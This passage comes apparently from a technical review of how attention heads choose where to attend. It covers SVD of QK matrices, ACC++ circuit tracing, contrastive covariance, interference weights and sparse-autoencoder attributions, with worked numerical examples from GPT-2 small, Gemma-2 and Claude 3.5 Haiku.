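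GPT-2 small's circuit for IOI has 26 heads. Adhikari suggests that training on many tasks at once may make such circuits more complicated than they need to be. That may be true, but GPT-2 small also has to handle names at varying positions in ordinary sentences. Two heads are enough here partly because each name is always in one of three fixed positions.

### A head that promotes brackets without matching them

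A head's weights can suggest an ability that its attention doesn't support. Panchal, an undergraduate, trained a character-level transformer with six layers of four heads on texts by Nietzsche, and looked for heads that copy. Each head's copying score came from the eigenvalues of its OV matrix, which maps input characters to output characters. The score was the sum of the eigenvalues' real parts divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and about 0 if positive and negative ones balance. L5H0 scored highest at 0.615, and the next-highest head scored 0.35.

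The OV matrix also seemed to encode some punctuation rules. Attending to a quotation mark raised the score of another quotation mark, and attending to an opening bracket raised the score of a closing one. To match brackets, the head would also have to attend to brackets that have not yet been closed.

On a few handwritten prompts, L5H0 attended to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current character, which makes it an induction head. When it did attend to brackets, it favoured the most recent one, whether or not it had been closed. In "A (B (C) D", for example, it attended more to the bracket before C, which is already closed, than to the one before B, which is still open.

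So the value side could support bracket completion while the query and key sides pick the wrong source. Panchal notes that these checks were observational and could fail under stronger tests. They involved reading attention patterns on a handful of prompts, without intervening on the model. Even so, a single clear counterexample counts against a claim that the head reliably finds the open bracket, and finding one only required looking at where the head attends.

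### Large contributions that do no good

So far, this report has counted an input as important if removing it changes something. But the connection behind that change might be a by-product of fitting many connections into one narrow residual stream, and it might remain because correcting it would damage something more useful. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, calls such connections interference weights and looks for them in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters.

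The model has four heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and no normalisation or biases, so it is possible to multiply out every path and list all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, MLP features and logits. The MLP features come from a separate network trained to imitate the MLP layer. About 105 million of the virtual weights belong to the heads' QK matrices and make up a complete version of the token-and-position split described earlier for GPT-2's first layer.

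In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

The researchers judge each weight by two measures. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight $w$ that feeds a token's logit directly, it is

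$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is how active the source is and $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. With $s=1$, a weight of 4 towards a token with a one-in-a-million probability scores 0.000008, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 30% scores 0.105. That is how the large "utions" weight can have so little effect. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative value.

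For QK weights the calculation has to combine where a head attends with what it finds there. Suppose a weight adds $m$ points to the score of source $k$, which has attention $A_k$. Let $v_k$ be what the head would add to the logits if it attended only to $k$, and $\bar v$ what it actually adds. Removing the weight changes the head's direct effect on the logits by

$$\frac{r-1}{r}\,\big(v_k-\bar v\big),\qquad r=1-A_k\big(1-e^{-m}\big).$$

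In the "Aunt Sally" example, removing the previous-token head's 4 points at "Sally" gives $r=0.066$. If "Sally" supplies 5 logit points at full attention and the other sources supply none, the bracket is 5 − 4.76 = 0.24 and the change is about −3.4, in line with the earlier calculation. If every source supplied the same 5 points, the bracket would be zero, and an input could redirect the head's attention completely without changing what the head writes.

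The researchers measured effectiveness over about 537 million tokens and estimated helpfulness for samples of the weights over a billion. Their main findings were these:

- The size of a weight is a poor guide. Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size.
- The most effective weights are nearly all helpful. Within each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight beats every harmful one by a factor of ten or more.
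- In the middle range of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights are mixed, and effectiveness can't tell them apart.
- QK weights show the same pattern, though they are generally less effective than weights that feed the logits directly.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But that still leaves some 50 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample had a positive average helpfulness, so even knowing exactly which weights help would not give a short list. The researchers suspect that tokens and single features are the wrong units, and that the model might look much simpler in other units.

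Large inputs can also cancel. One MLP feature in the model responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive direct inputs come from positions. The positional inputs it receives through the heads are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the sum is roughly constant. Ranking the direct inputs by size would wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position.

How helpful a weight is depends on the text used to measure it. A weight that does harm in this training data might help on other text, and one that matters only in rare contexts will look almost useless on average. The measure also takes a lot of computation even for this model, and the researchers say that neither measure scales well to frontier models except for weights that feed the logits.

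### What a small model makes possible

Adhikari's models have a vocabulary of only eight tokens, so a table of token matches for one head has 64 entries and can be read in full without summarising it by its eigenvalues. Testing all 60 possible sequences also removes any doubt about whether the prompts were representative, although it leaves no unseen sequences on which to check the model.

When a task has a known algorithm, researchers can test whether a model uses it, but the model may have learned another one. For example, the standard way to parse nested brackets is with a stack, but two-layer transformers trained on such strings typically have attention patterns that don't quite match the pattern a stack would produce. The bracket classifier also checks the first bracket separately, although the count and horizon tests already cover that case.

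A model can also be trained to be easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues force most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. They then prune the model to the circuit responsible for a given task, and parts of that circuit often correspond to natural concepts. Transformer Circuits Thread reports that sparser weights make the model somewhat less capable, and that a replication by Drori found circuits that were small and readable but could misrepresent what the model computes. A short list of inputs to a head therefore needs the same causal checks in a sparse model as in any other.

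## Which directions within a component's output does the head respond to?

A component's contribution to an attention score is a single number, but the component writes a vector that can hold several kinds of information. For example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small write both the position of the first "Bob" and, more weakly, the fact that "Bob" is the name to avoid. A table of components has one row per head, so it combines the effects of both in one number.

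Comparing whole outputs also produces a long list of inputs, because most earlier heads write at least something into the query or key subspace of any later head (Franco and Crovella, 2024, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*). The list might be much shorter if the head's attention depends on only a few directions.

### Pairs of directions in the QK matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head's QK matrix it gives

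$$W_{QK}=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each piece has a query direction $u_k$, a key direction $v_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$. The directions have length 1, the query directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the key directions. In GPT-2 small a head has at most 64 such pieces. The attention score becomes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

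Each term is the product of three numbers: how far the query position's vector extends along $u_k$, how far the source position's vector extends along $v_k$, and the strength. If these are 3, 1.5 and 2 (with the square root included in the strength), the term adds 9 to the score. If the source vector has nothing along $v_k$, the term is zero, however far the query vector extends along $u_k$.

Both stream vectors are sums over components, so each term splits again by component. The table below shows this split for the key side of the "Aunt Sally" example, using invented numbers and a head with only three pairs of directions.

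| Component at "Sally" | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Position | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Previous-token head | 4.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| First MLP | 0.1 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 8.2 |

The totals on the right are unchanged. The new columns show that the previous-token head acts almost entirely through the first pair, and the first MLP almost entirely through the second pair.

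### Channels between known heads

Composition scores had been too noisy to pick out known connections in GPT-2 small, so Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used the SVD to refine them. They split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 pieces and scored each piece separately. One piece of the S-inhibition head L8H6 scored far higher with the name mover L9H9 than any other, five standard deviations above the average piece. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of an S-inhibition head usually weakened the name mover's preference for attending to the right name by 7–14%, though for L7H3 it had little effect. They also replaced the output of L8H10 with multiples of one direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the name mover avoided the first or second name in the prompt, whatever the names were. This agrees with the path-patching result that these heads mostly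 send information about position. They found no such low-dimensional channel from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads.

They started from connections others had already found and picked one or two pieces by hand. Franco and Crovella instead split the reading head's QK matrix and chose directions based on the prompt. Their rule treats the largest group of terms in the score that sums to zero or less as noise. If a score of 8 splits into 5, 3, 1, 1, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four sum to zero, so the rule keeps only 5 and 3. On IOI prompts, it usually kept 20 or fewer terms, and often just 2 or 3.

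That is weaker evidence of sparseness than it appears, because the rule can produce a short list from terms that are all the same size. If a score consists of 34 terms of +1 and 30 terms of −1, the rule sets aside 60 of them and keeps 4, even though those 4 are no larger than the other 30 positive terms.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) turned the idea into a method with a causal criterion, attention-causal communication (ACC). The method looks for a small set of components and a small subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace.

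### ACC++ step by step

ACC chose the components and the subspace separately, so a component could enter the result together with directions in which it had written nothing important. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, revised it into ACC++, which works on one head and one pair of positions at a time:

1. Choose a head, a query position and a source position that gets an unusually large weight. Decide whether to explain the query side or the key side.
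2. Split the stream into component outputs, and split each output along the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A last-layer head in GPT-2 small has 145 × 64 = 9,280 candidates on each side.
3. Calculate what each candidate adds to the score at every source position, and from this estimate how much it adds to the attention weight.
4. Remove the candidate with the highest estimate and recompute the weight. Repeat until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

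To trace a whole circuit, the procedure starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats these steps for each head it reaches. It needs only one run of the model because it recomputes the attention weights from saved terms.

The threshold is $k/n$, or $k$ times an even share of attention across $n$ source positions. Franco and colleagues used $k=2.5$ for IOI, which is 12.5% at the twentieth token. They chose $k$ by plotting attention weights in several models. The curves bent at between 1.5 and 2.5 times an even share, where attention changes from nearly uniform to concentrated. They describe this as a heuristic, and a lower threshold gives larger circuits.

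On the key side, ACC++ removes a candidate from every source position at once, so it avoids the kind of artificial difference caused by zeroing the first MLP at "Sally" alone.

Removing candidates cumulatively also helps when two inputs are interchangeable. After ACC++ removed one, the weight would still be high, so it would remove the other too, and both would end up on the list.

### Estimating the effect after softmax

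The estimates in step 3 come from integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a model's output among its inputs. ACC++ multiplies all the head's scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1. At 0 the attention is spread evenly, and at 1 it is the real pattern. Along the way it adds up the effect of each candidate's small increases:

$$\text{attribution}=\int_0^1 A_{ij}(t)\Big(r_j-\sum_{j'}A_{ij'}(t)\,r_{j'}\Big)\,dt .$$

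Here $r_j$ is the candidate's contribution at source position $j$, and $A(t)$ is the attention pattern at that stage. The integrand is the local measure from the discussion of scores. That measure fails when softmax is saturated, but integrating fixes much of this because attention is still moving towards "Sally" early in the path.

ACC used a linear substitute for softmax. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on that method by Franco and Crovella, defines relative attention as a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. Because this measure is linear, it is easy to divide among components, but the average weights all the other positions equally, even those whose scores are too low to compete for attention.

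The next table compares the two measures on the earlier example, with an added fifth component that lowers the score of "was" by 6 points. For simplicity, it uses whole components, not single directions.

| Component | "Aunt" | "Sally" | "was" | Relative attention | Integrated gradients (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −3.1 |
| Position | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
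| Previous-token head | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 50.5 |
| First MLP | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fifth component | 0 | 0 | −6 | 3.0 | 16.0 |
| Total | 4.2 | 8.2 | −1.2 | 6.7 | 64.9 |

The last column adds up to the difference between the actual weight on "Sally" (98.2%) and an even share (33.3%). The first MLP gets no credit under either measure. The fifth component gets three quarters as much credit as the previous-token head under relative attention, but less than a third as much under integrated gradients.

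Integrated gradients still overestimate the effect of the fifth component, whose removal barely lowers the weight on "Sally". This matters less in ACC++, which uses the estimates only to choose the order of removal and uses the real softmax to determine when to stop. However, ACC++ never updates the estimates as it removes components, so the list it produces may not be the shortest possible.

### Biases and rotary embeddings

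The SVD relies on a formula in which one fixed matrix connects two stream vectors. This formula doesn't hold when a model uses biases or rotary embeddings, and Merullo and colleagues therefore list rotary models as a limitation of their method. ACC++ handles both biases and rotary embeddings by moving them out of the matrix and into the stream vectors.

If $W_Q$ can produce any query, as it normally can, it maps some constant vector in the residual stream to the query bias $b_Q$. Adding that vector to $x_i$ has the same effect as adding $b_Q$ to the query. The key bias works the same way.

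For rotary embeddings, write $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$ and $W_Q^{+}$ for the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, so that $W_Q W_Q^{+}$ is the identity. Replace the stream vector with

$$x_i'=W_Q^{+}R_iW_Q\,x_i .$$

Multiplying this by $W_Q$ gives $R_iW_Qx_i$, the rotated query. With the matching change to the key side, $x_i'^\top W_{QK}\,x_j'$ gives the correct score up to the usual scaling, and each head needs only one SVD. Franco and colleagues checked that the query and key matrices of their three models are well-conditioned enough for these inversions to be accurate.

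The change makes singular directions harder to interpret, though, because the rotation depends on position. If a component writes the same vector at two positions, its output can fall on different singular directions. A singular direction in a rotary model therefore doesn't correspond to one fixed direction in the residual stream.

### Smaller circuits, and what the signals mean

Franco and colleagues traced circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. These are the average sizes per prompt on the IOI task:

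| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

Most of the signals used only one singular direction. A smaller circuit isn't necessarily better, because ACC++ stops once the attention weight falls below the threshold and leaves out anything else that supported it. Franco and colleagues also compared the circuits with published ones. ACC++ did about as well as ACC in precision and recall, and its circuits were broadly consistent with those from patching-based methods such as ACDC and edge attribution patching. So the components that ACC++ dropped weren't needed to match the known circuits. The published circuits consist only of components, so the comparison can't show whether ACC++ picked the right directions within them.

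Interventions give some evidence that the selected directions matter. Removing or amplifying the selected signals changed performance on IOI substantially, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. The interventions barely changed the residual stream (cosine similarity before and after was about 0.99), so they are unlikely to have worked simply by pushing the model into an abnormal state.

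To interpret the signals, Franco and colleagues collected pairs of tokens from ordinary text on which each signal was strong. A language model wrote a short description of the pattern, and a language model judge labelled which examples fit it from a mix of strong and random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge labelled strong examples as fitting significantly more often than random ones.

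| Model | Signals tested | Judged interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

For comparison, features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to separate such patterns, had a median accuracy of 0.76 in earlier work. The criterion only requires a description to do better than chance, so a description can pass while missing much of what the signal does. The share also falls to less than a third in the largest model. The two models with lower shares both use rotary embeddings, which may contribute to the difference, but three models are too few to tell.

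### Different prompts, different signals

Because ACC++ traces each prompt separately, it can show whether a model solves every version of a task the same way. Franco and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and two orders of the names. The right answer is the first name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and the second name in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

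In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording of the template made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead. Averaging over all the prompts, as most patching studies do, would have hidden both patterns.

In GPT-2, the main difference between the two name orders was in the signals that the name mover head L9H9 received. When the right answer came second, four heads wrote a feature at "Kelly" whose automatic description was "second item in a parallel pair". The S-inhibition head L8H6 wrote the same feature at the final "to", and this match made L9H9 attend to "Kelly". When the right answer came first, L9H9 relied on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

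Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms that share a head. The signals L9H9 received at the final "to" pointed in partly opposite directions in the two groups (their cosine similarity was negative). That would also happen if a single direction indicated "first" with one sign and "second" with the other, as Merullo and colleagues found for L8H10. Some of the difference may therefore come from one mechanism whose signal changes sign, although the two groups' circuits also differ in which components and directions they use.

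Signals can also vary when the components stay the same. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the IOI circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts used many of the same components. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive because four languages give only six pairs to compare.

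### Finding a subspace by contrast

Lee and colleagues begin with a feature they want to find and look for the directions that carry it. Their contrastive covariance method works on a head's queries and keys directly. For each query $q$, it takes one key that matches the query on the chosen feature and another that doesn't, with everything else kept the same. It then averages the products of queries and keys in each group and subtracts:

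$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top\mid\text{match}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^\top\mid\text{no match}\big].$$

A two-dimensional case shows why this works. Let the query be $(a,b)$, where each number is 1 or −1 at random. The matching key is $(a,c)$ and the other is $(-a,c)$, with $c$ random as well. On average $a\times a$ is 1, $a\times(-a)$ is −1, and all the other products are zero. So

$$\Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

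which singles out the first coordinate. In general, the SVD of $\Delta C$ gives one set of directions for queries and another for keys. The number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size estimates how many dimensions the feature takes up.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads trained on an artificial task. Each of 16 items had two hidden properties and a label, and the head had to find the item whose properties matched a given vector. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for both properties whenever both fit into the head together. As a causal test, the researchers swapped the parts of two items' keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. Swapping both properties moved all the attention from the right item to the other one, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

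They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in these models attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping this five-dimensional part between two keys moved some but not all of the attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, so these heads also respond to something the method didn't capture.

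In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues used prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and then asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head could find the box by the order of the pairs (jam came second) or by the object's identity. They found a subspace of two or three dimensions for order and one of nine or ten for identity. Swapping either the order or the identity part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

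Another way to split the score is to divide the query into its projection onto the order subspace, the projection of what is left onto the identity subspace, and the remainder. These three parts add up to the query, so their scores add up to the full score, and the remainder's score is the part that neither feature explains. In one example, part of the score from the order subspace went to the wrong box, a mistake that a plot of the attention pattern could hide. If the two subspaces overlap, the score from the overlap is counted under whichever subspace comes first.

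This split doesn't name the components that wrote each feature. ACC++ does, but it has to work out afterwards what its signals mean.

### Are these the model's directions or the method's?

The SVD returns directions at right angles even when the model's features aren't. Suppose a head matches two features, each with itself, and their directions are unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$, 60 degrees apart. The QK matrix is $f_1f_1^\top+f_2f_2^\top$. Its singular directions lie along $f_1+f_2$ and $f_1-f_2$, with strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, and neither is one of the features. An input that contains only the first feature shows up in both. If a head with 64 dimensions matches more than 64 features, they can't all be at right angles, so the singular directions can't line up with all of them. When two strengths are equal, the SVD's directions aren't unique.

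Singular directions don't depend on the basis chosen for a head's internal space. Wang points out that rotating this space leaves the QK matrix unchanged. Some evidence also suggests that the model uses these directions. Merullo and colleagues swapped the S-inhibition directions between matched prompts, which reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and switched the answer in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose reduced the logit difference by 111.5% and switched the answer in 45.1% of cases. Directions taken from the weights did nearly as well as one fitted to the task, at least for this well-studied connection.

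Contrastive covariance doesn't force different features to be at right angles, but a person has to define each feature. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions may not match the units the model uses, as happened in their artificial task. Heads with enough dimensions split each property further into independent parts. When a head had too few, it represented both properties in overlapping directions (superposition), and the method no longer recovered their true sizes. The swapping tests show that a subspace affects attention, but any subspace containing part of what the head uses would also affect it.

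One could compare the two approaches on the same heads. If the subspace for a category lay mostly within one or two singular directions, that would be good evidence for both methods, because one chooses its directions from the weights alone and the other from a contrast between examples. If the subspace were spread over dozens of singular directions, the short lists from ACC++ would be harder to interpret as lists of features.

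A direction is hard to interpret from the query or key side alone, as an example from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows. The paper splits the query and key weights into a different kind of piece. One query piece is strongly active on forms of "to be", yet it has no causal importance on some of these words, because it affects attention only when an earlier token activates a key piece that interacts with it.

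## What do learned features add to the account?

Contrastive covariance finds only features that a person has defined beforehand, and singular directions come without labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many directions from a model's activations. Each direction is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. Several heads and MLP layers may write to the same feature, so a list of features shows what information a head responded to but not which component supplied it.

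### Rewriting the score as pairs of features

An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a vector from a few entries in its list. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe the usual design. For a vector $x$ it computes

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=\sum_m f_m\,d_m+b .$$

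ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so $f_m$, the activation of feature $m$, is never negative. Each $d_m$ is a vector of length 1, and $b$ is a learned constant, the bias. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most activations at zero. The reconstruction error is $\varepsilon=x-\hat x$.

Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and put these sums into the attention score. With the normalisation step treated as linear, and $g_n$ for the activations at the source position, their QK attributions are the terms of

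$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\Big(\sum_m f_m d_m+b+\varepsilon_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}\Big(\sum_n g_n d_n+b+\varepsilon_j\Big).$$

This is the same bilinear split as for components, and it is exact because it includes the errors. With 50 active features on each side, there are 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and show each term's query-side and key-side labels together.

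For the "Aunt Sally" example, a much shortened version might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Query side (rows), key side (columns) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" | "First name" | Bias | Error | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" feature | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Error | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Column total | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 8.2 |

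### What the bias and error terms do to a ranking

The third-largest cell, 1.0, pairs the two biases. Like a head's own key bias, the bias column cancels in the softmax, apart from differences in the normalisation scale. The bias row does not cancel, and its 1.5 would mean that the head tends to attend to first names whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues found this kind of interaction in the heads they studied.

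How much of a score falls under "bias" also depends on the SAE. The constant $b$ is a learned part of the SAE, not the language model, so another SAE with a different constant would divide the same score differently.

Errors are harder to deal with. In the table, the terms with an error on at least one side add up to 2.6 of the 8.2 points, or 32%. Their share of the lead "Sally" has over a rival token could be much larger. If the same terms add up to 0.4 at the rival token "was", they account for 2.2 of the 3.4 points by which "Sally" leads, or 65%. A ranking that drops them would then look complete but explain less than half of the lead.

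Sorting by size also favours concepts that the SAE represents with a single feature. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs often split a concept with only two values into many features. If a match worth 4 points is spread evenly over ten features on each side, it appears as 100 entries of 0.04 each, which all rank far below a weaker match that appears as a single entry of 0.5.

An SAE's reconstruction error can contain information the head uses. Makelov and colleagues showed this for L10H0, a name mover head in GPT-2 small. Its query at the end of an IOI prompt encodes both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. SAEs trained on these queries learned clear features for the correct names but very few for the repeated names, across a wide range of training settings. When the researchers shrank the part of the query that encodes the correct name, more features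 for the repeated name appeared. In what they call feature occlusion, an SAE can miss a concept merely because another has a slightly longer vector.

They could see the gap because they had also built a dictionary by hand. For each name in each role, and for each order of the names, they averaged a head's queries or keys over the matching prompts and subtracted the overall average. With these features, most of the products in L10H0's attention scores were close to zero. The repeated name and the order of the names mattered, as the known circuit predicts. Unexpectedly, the product between the right name in the query and the right name in the key was negative. L10H0 therefore attends less to both names and relies on position to choose between them. The right name's part of the query came from L9H6 and L9H9, the two name movers one layer earlier.

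### Head loadings

A QK attribution covers one head and one pair of positions, so a researcher still has to decide which of a large model's many heads to look at. Kamath and colleagues choose them with attribution graphs. In the version that Transformer Circuits Thread describes, the nodes are active features, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and output logits, and the edges are linear effects calculated with frozen attention patterns. A head loading is the part of one edge that runs through one head:

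$$\text{loading}_h=a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\,v_s\big)\,A^h_{ts} .$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. Suppose the activations are 5 and 2. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV product of 0.3 has a loading of 2.7. A head with an attention weight of 0.95 and an OV product of 0.01 has a loading of about 0.1, so we don't need to explain its attention pattern to understand this edge.

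The formula works only for features in adjacent layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information moving between features five layers apart can pass through any one head or none at each step, which gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes. Training an SAE at every layer breaks each long route into steps that involve a single head. However, effects that pass through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt being analyzed. Two other designs kept more of the linearity, but their errors accumulated across layers and came to dominate the graph.

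### What the features showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues used the loadings to pick 3 to 10% of the heads. Turning down the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in those heads stopped the copying. They scaled the feature to negative values as well as towards zero. A negative value removes the input's contribution and also turns the head's attention away from the token.

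A longer version of the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". Two matches contributed to the score. "Mary" features in the query matched "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. The cross terms, which pair a feature from one match with a feature from the other, were weak. They would be strong if the head compared a single blend of the two. For example, if the blend had weights of 2 and 1 on both sides, the matches would contribute 4 and 1, and each cross term would contribute 2. The head therefore makes at least two separate comparisons. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, since several other interactions also contributed.

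The third prompt is a French request for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Haiku completes with "grand" (big). The earlier graph had an edge from "small" to "large" features but didn't explain the change in meaning. The loadings traced that change to a limited set of heads. Turning down "opposite" features on the query side of these heads made "grand" much less likely, and Haiku instead predicted words that mean "small", such as "faible". Turning down "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

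A multiple-choice question shows how the query bias can matter. Haiku had to say whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The heads that brought "B" to the answer matched "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the match came from the query bias, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this mechanism by turning the "correct answer" features down on option B and up on A or C, and report that the results supported it. They could not fully work out how the model had marked 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

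In the last case, Haiku had to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance" heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance" heads that do so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. The yellow-banana product was positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, and the red-banana product had the opposite signs. Adding a "red" feature to the query side and suppressing a "yellow" one changed the attention of both groups and switched the answer from yes to no. Because the researchers measured the attention as well as the answer, this is better evidence about the heads' inputs than a changed answer alone. The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

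The method has two gaps besides the errors. It explains the score for one source position at a time, but softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores at all the others. The data include the negative terms at those other positions, but a person has to look through them to find the important ones. The analyses also left out the effect of token position. In a text with several titled names, the match that draws attention from "Sally" to "Aunt" would fit every title, so something else has to direct attention to the nearest one. In models with rotary embeddings, an SAE trained on the residual stream can't find positional information that enters only through the rotation.

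### Training on the attention pattern itself

An SAE trained on the residual stream learns features for everything in the stream, including much that a given attention layer ignores. The 2024 post *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* instead trains features to reproduce the attention patterns. Two networks take the stream before a layer as input, and one produces queries for all the layer's heads while the other produces keys, each through a small number of active features. Training penalises the difference between the resulting attention patterns and the real ones, so the networks aren't penalised for losing information that softmax would discard.

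A second round of training identifies which pairs of query and key features matter. The weights alone give every pair a strength in each head, but the largest strengths can belong to features that never occur together. The researchers therefore multiply each strength by a trainable number, with a penalty that pushes the number to zero unless the pair helps reproduce the attention patterns.

They tried this on three layers of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features on each side. That allows 2,400 × 2,400 × 12, or about 69 million, combinations of query feature, key feature and head, of which 25,000 to 51,000 survived. The reduction is less impressive than it looks, because between 80% and 95% of the features had stopped being active during training. Among the live features, the second round removed 80–90% of the pairs. The live features were few:

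| Layer (first layer = 0) | Live query features | Live key features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

According to a co-author's comment on the post, dictionaries trained to reproduce the vectors themselves needed about 16,000 features to produce comparable patterns, though the group spent little time on that comparison. This fits the idea that a head ignores most of what it receives. Putting the reconstructed patterns into the model preserved almost all of its performance. But this was a fairly easy test, because removing the patterns did less damage than removing other parts of the model.

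The name mover L10H0 and the copy-suppression head L10H7 had the same top pair of features on IOI prompts, with a key feature active on names. This pair helps explain why both heads attend to names, but not why they prefer "Alice" to "Bob", because the key feature is active on names in general. Another query feature was active on most text and matched a key feature active only on the first token, so attention sinks may depend partly on an input and not only on biases. Many of the other pairs were hard to interpret.

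Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried a stricter version, in which each query feature can match only one key feature. They struggled to get the normalised error below about 0.25 unless they used nearly as many active features as the head has dimensions. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the fit, however many features they allowed. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for surnames and one for syllables that begin with C or K. They suspect that one-dimensional matches are too simple for real attention patterns, but they present all of these results as preliminary.

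### Features carried by several heads

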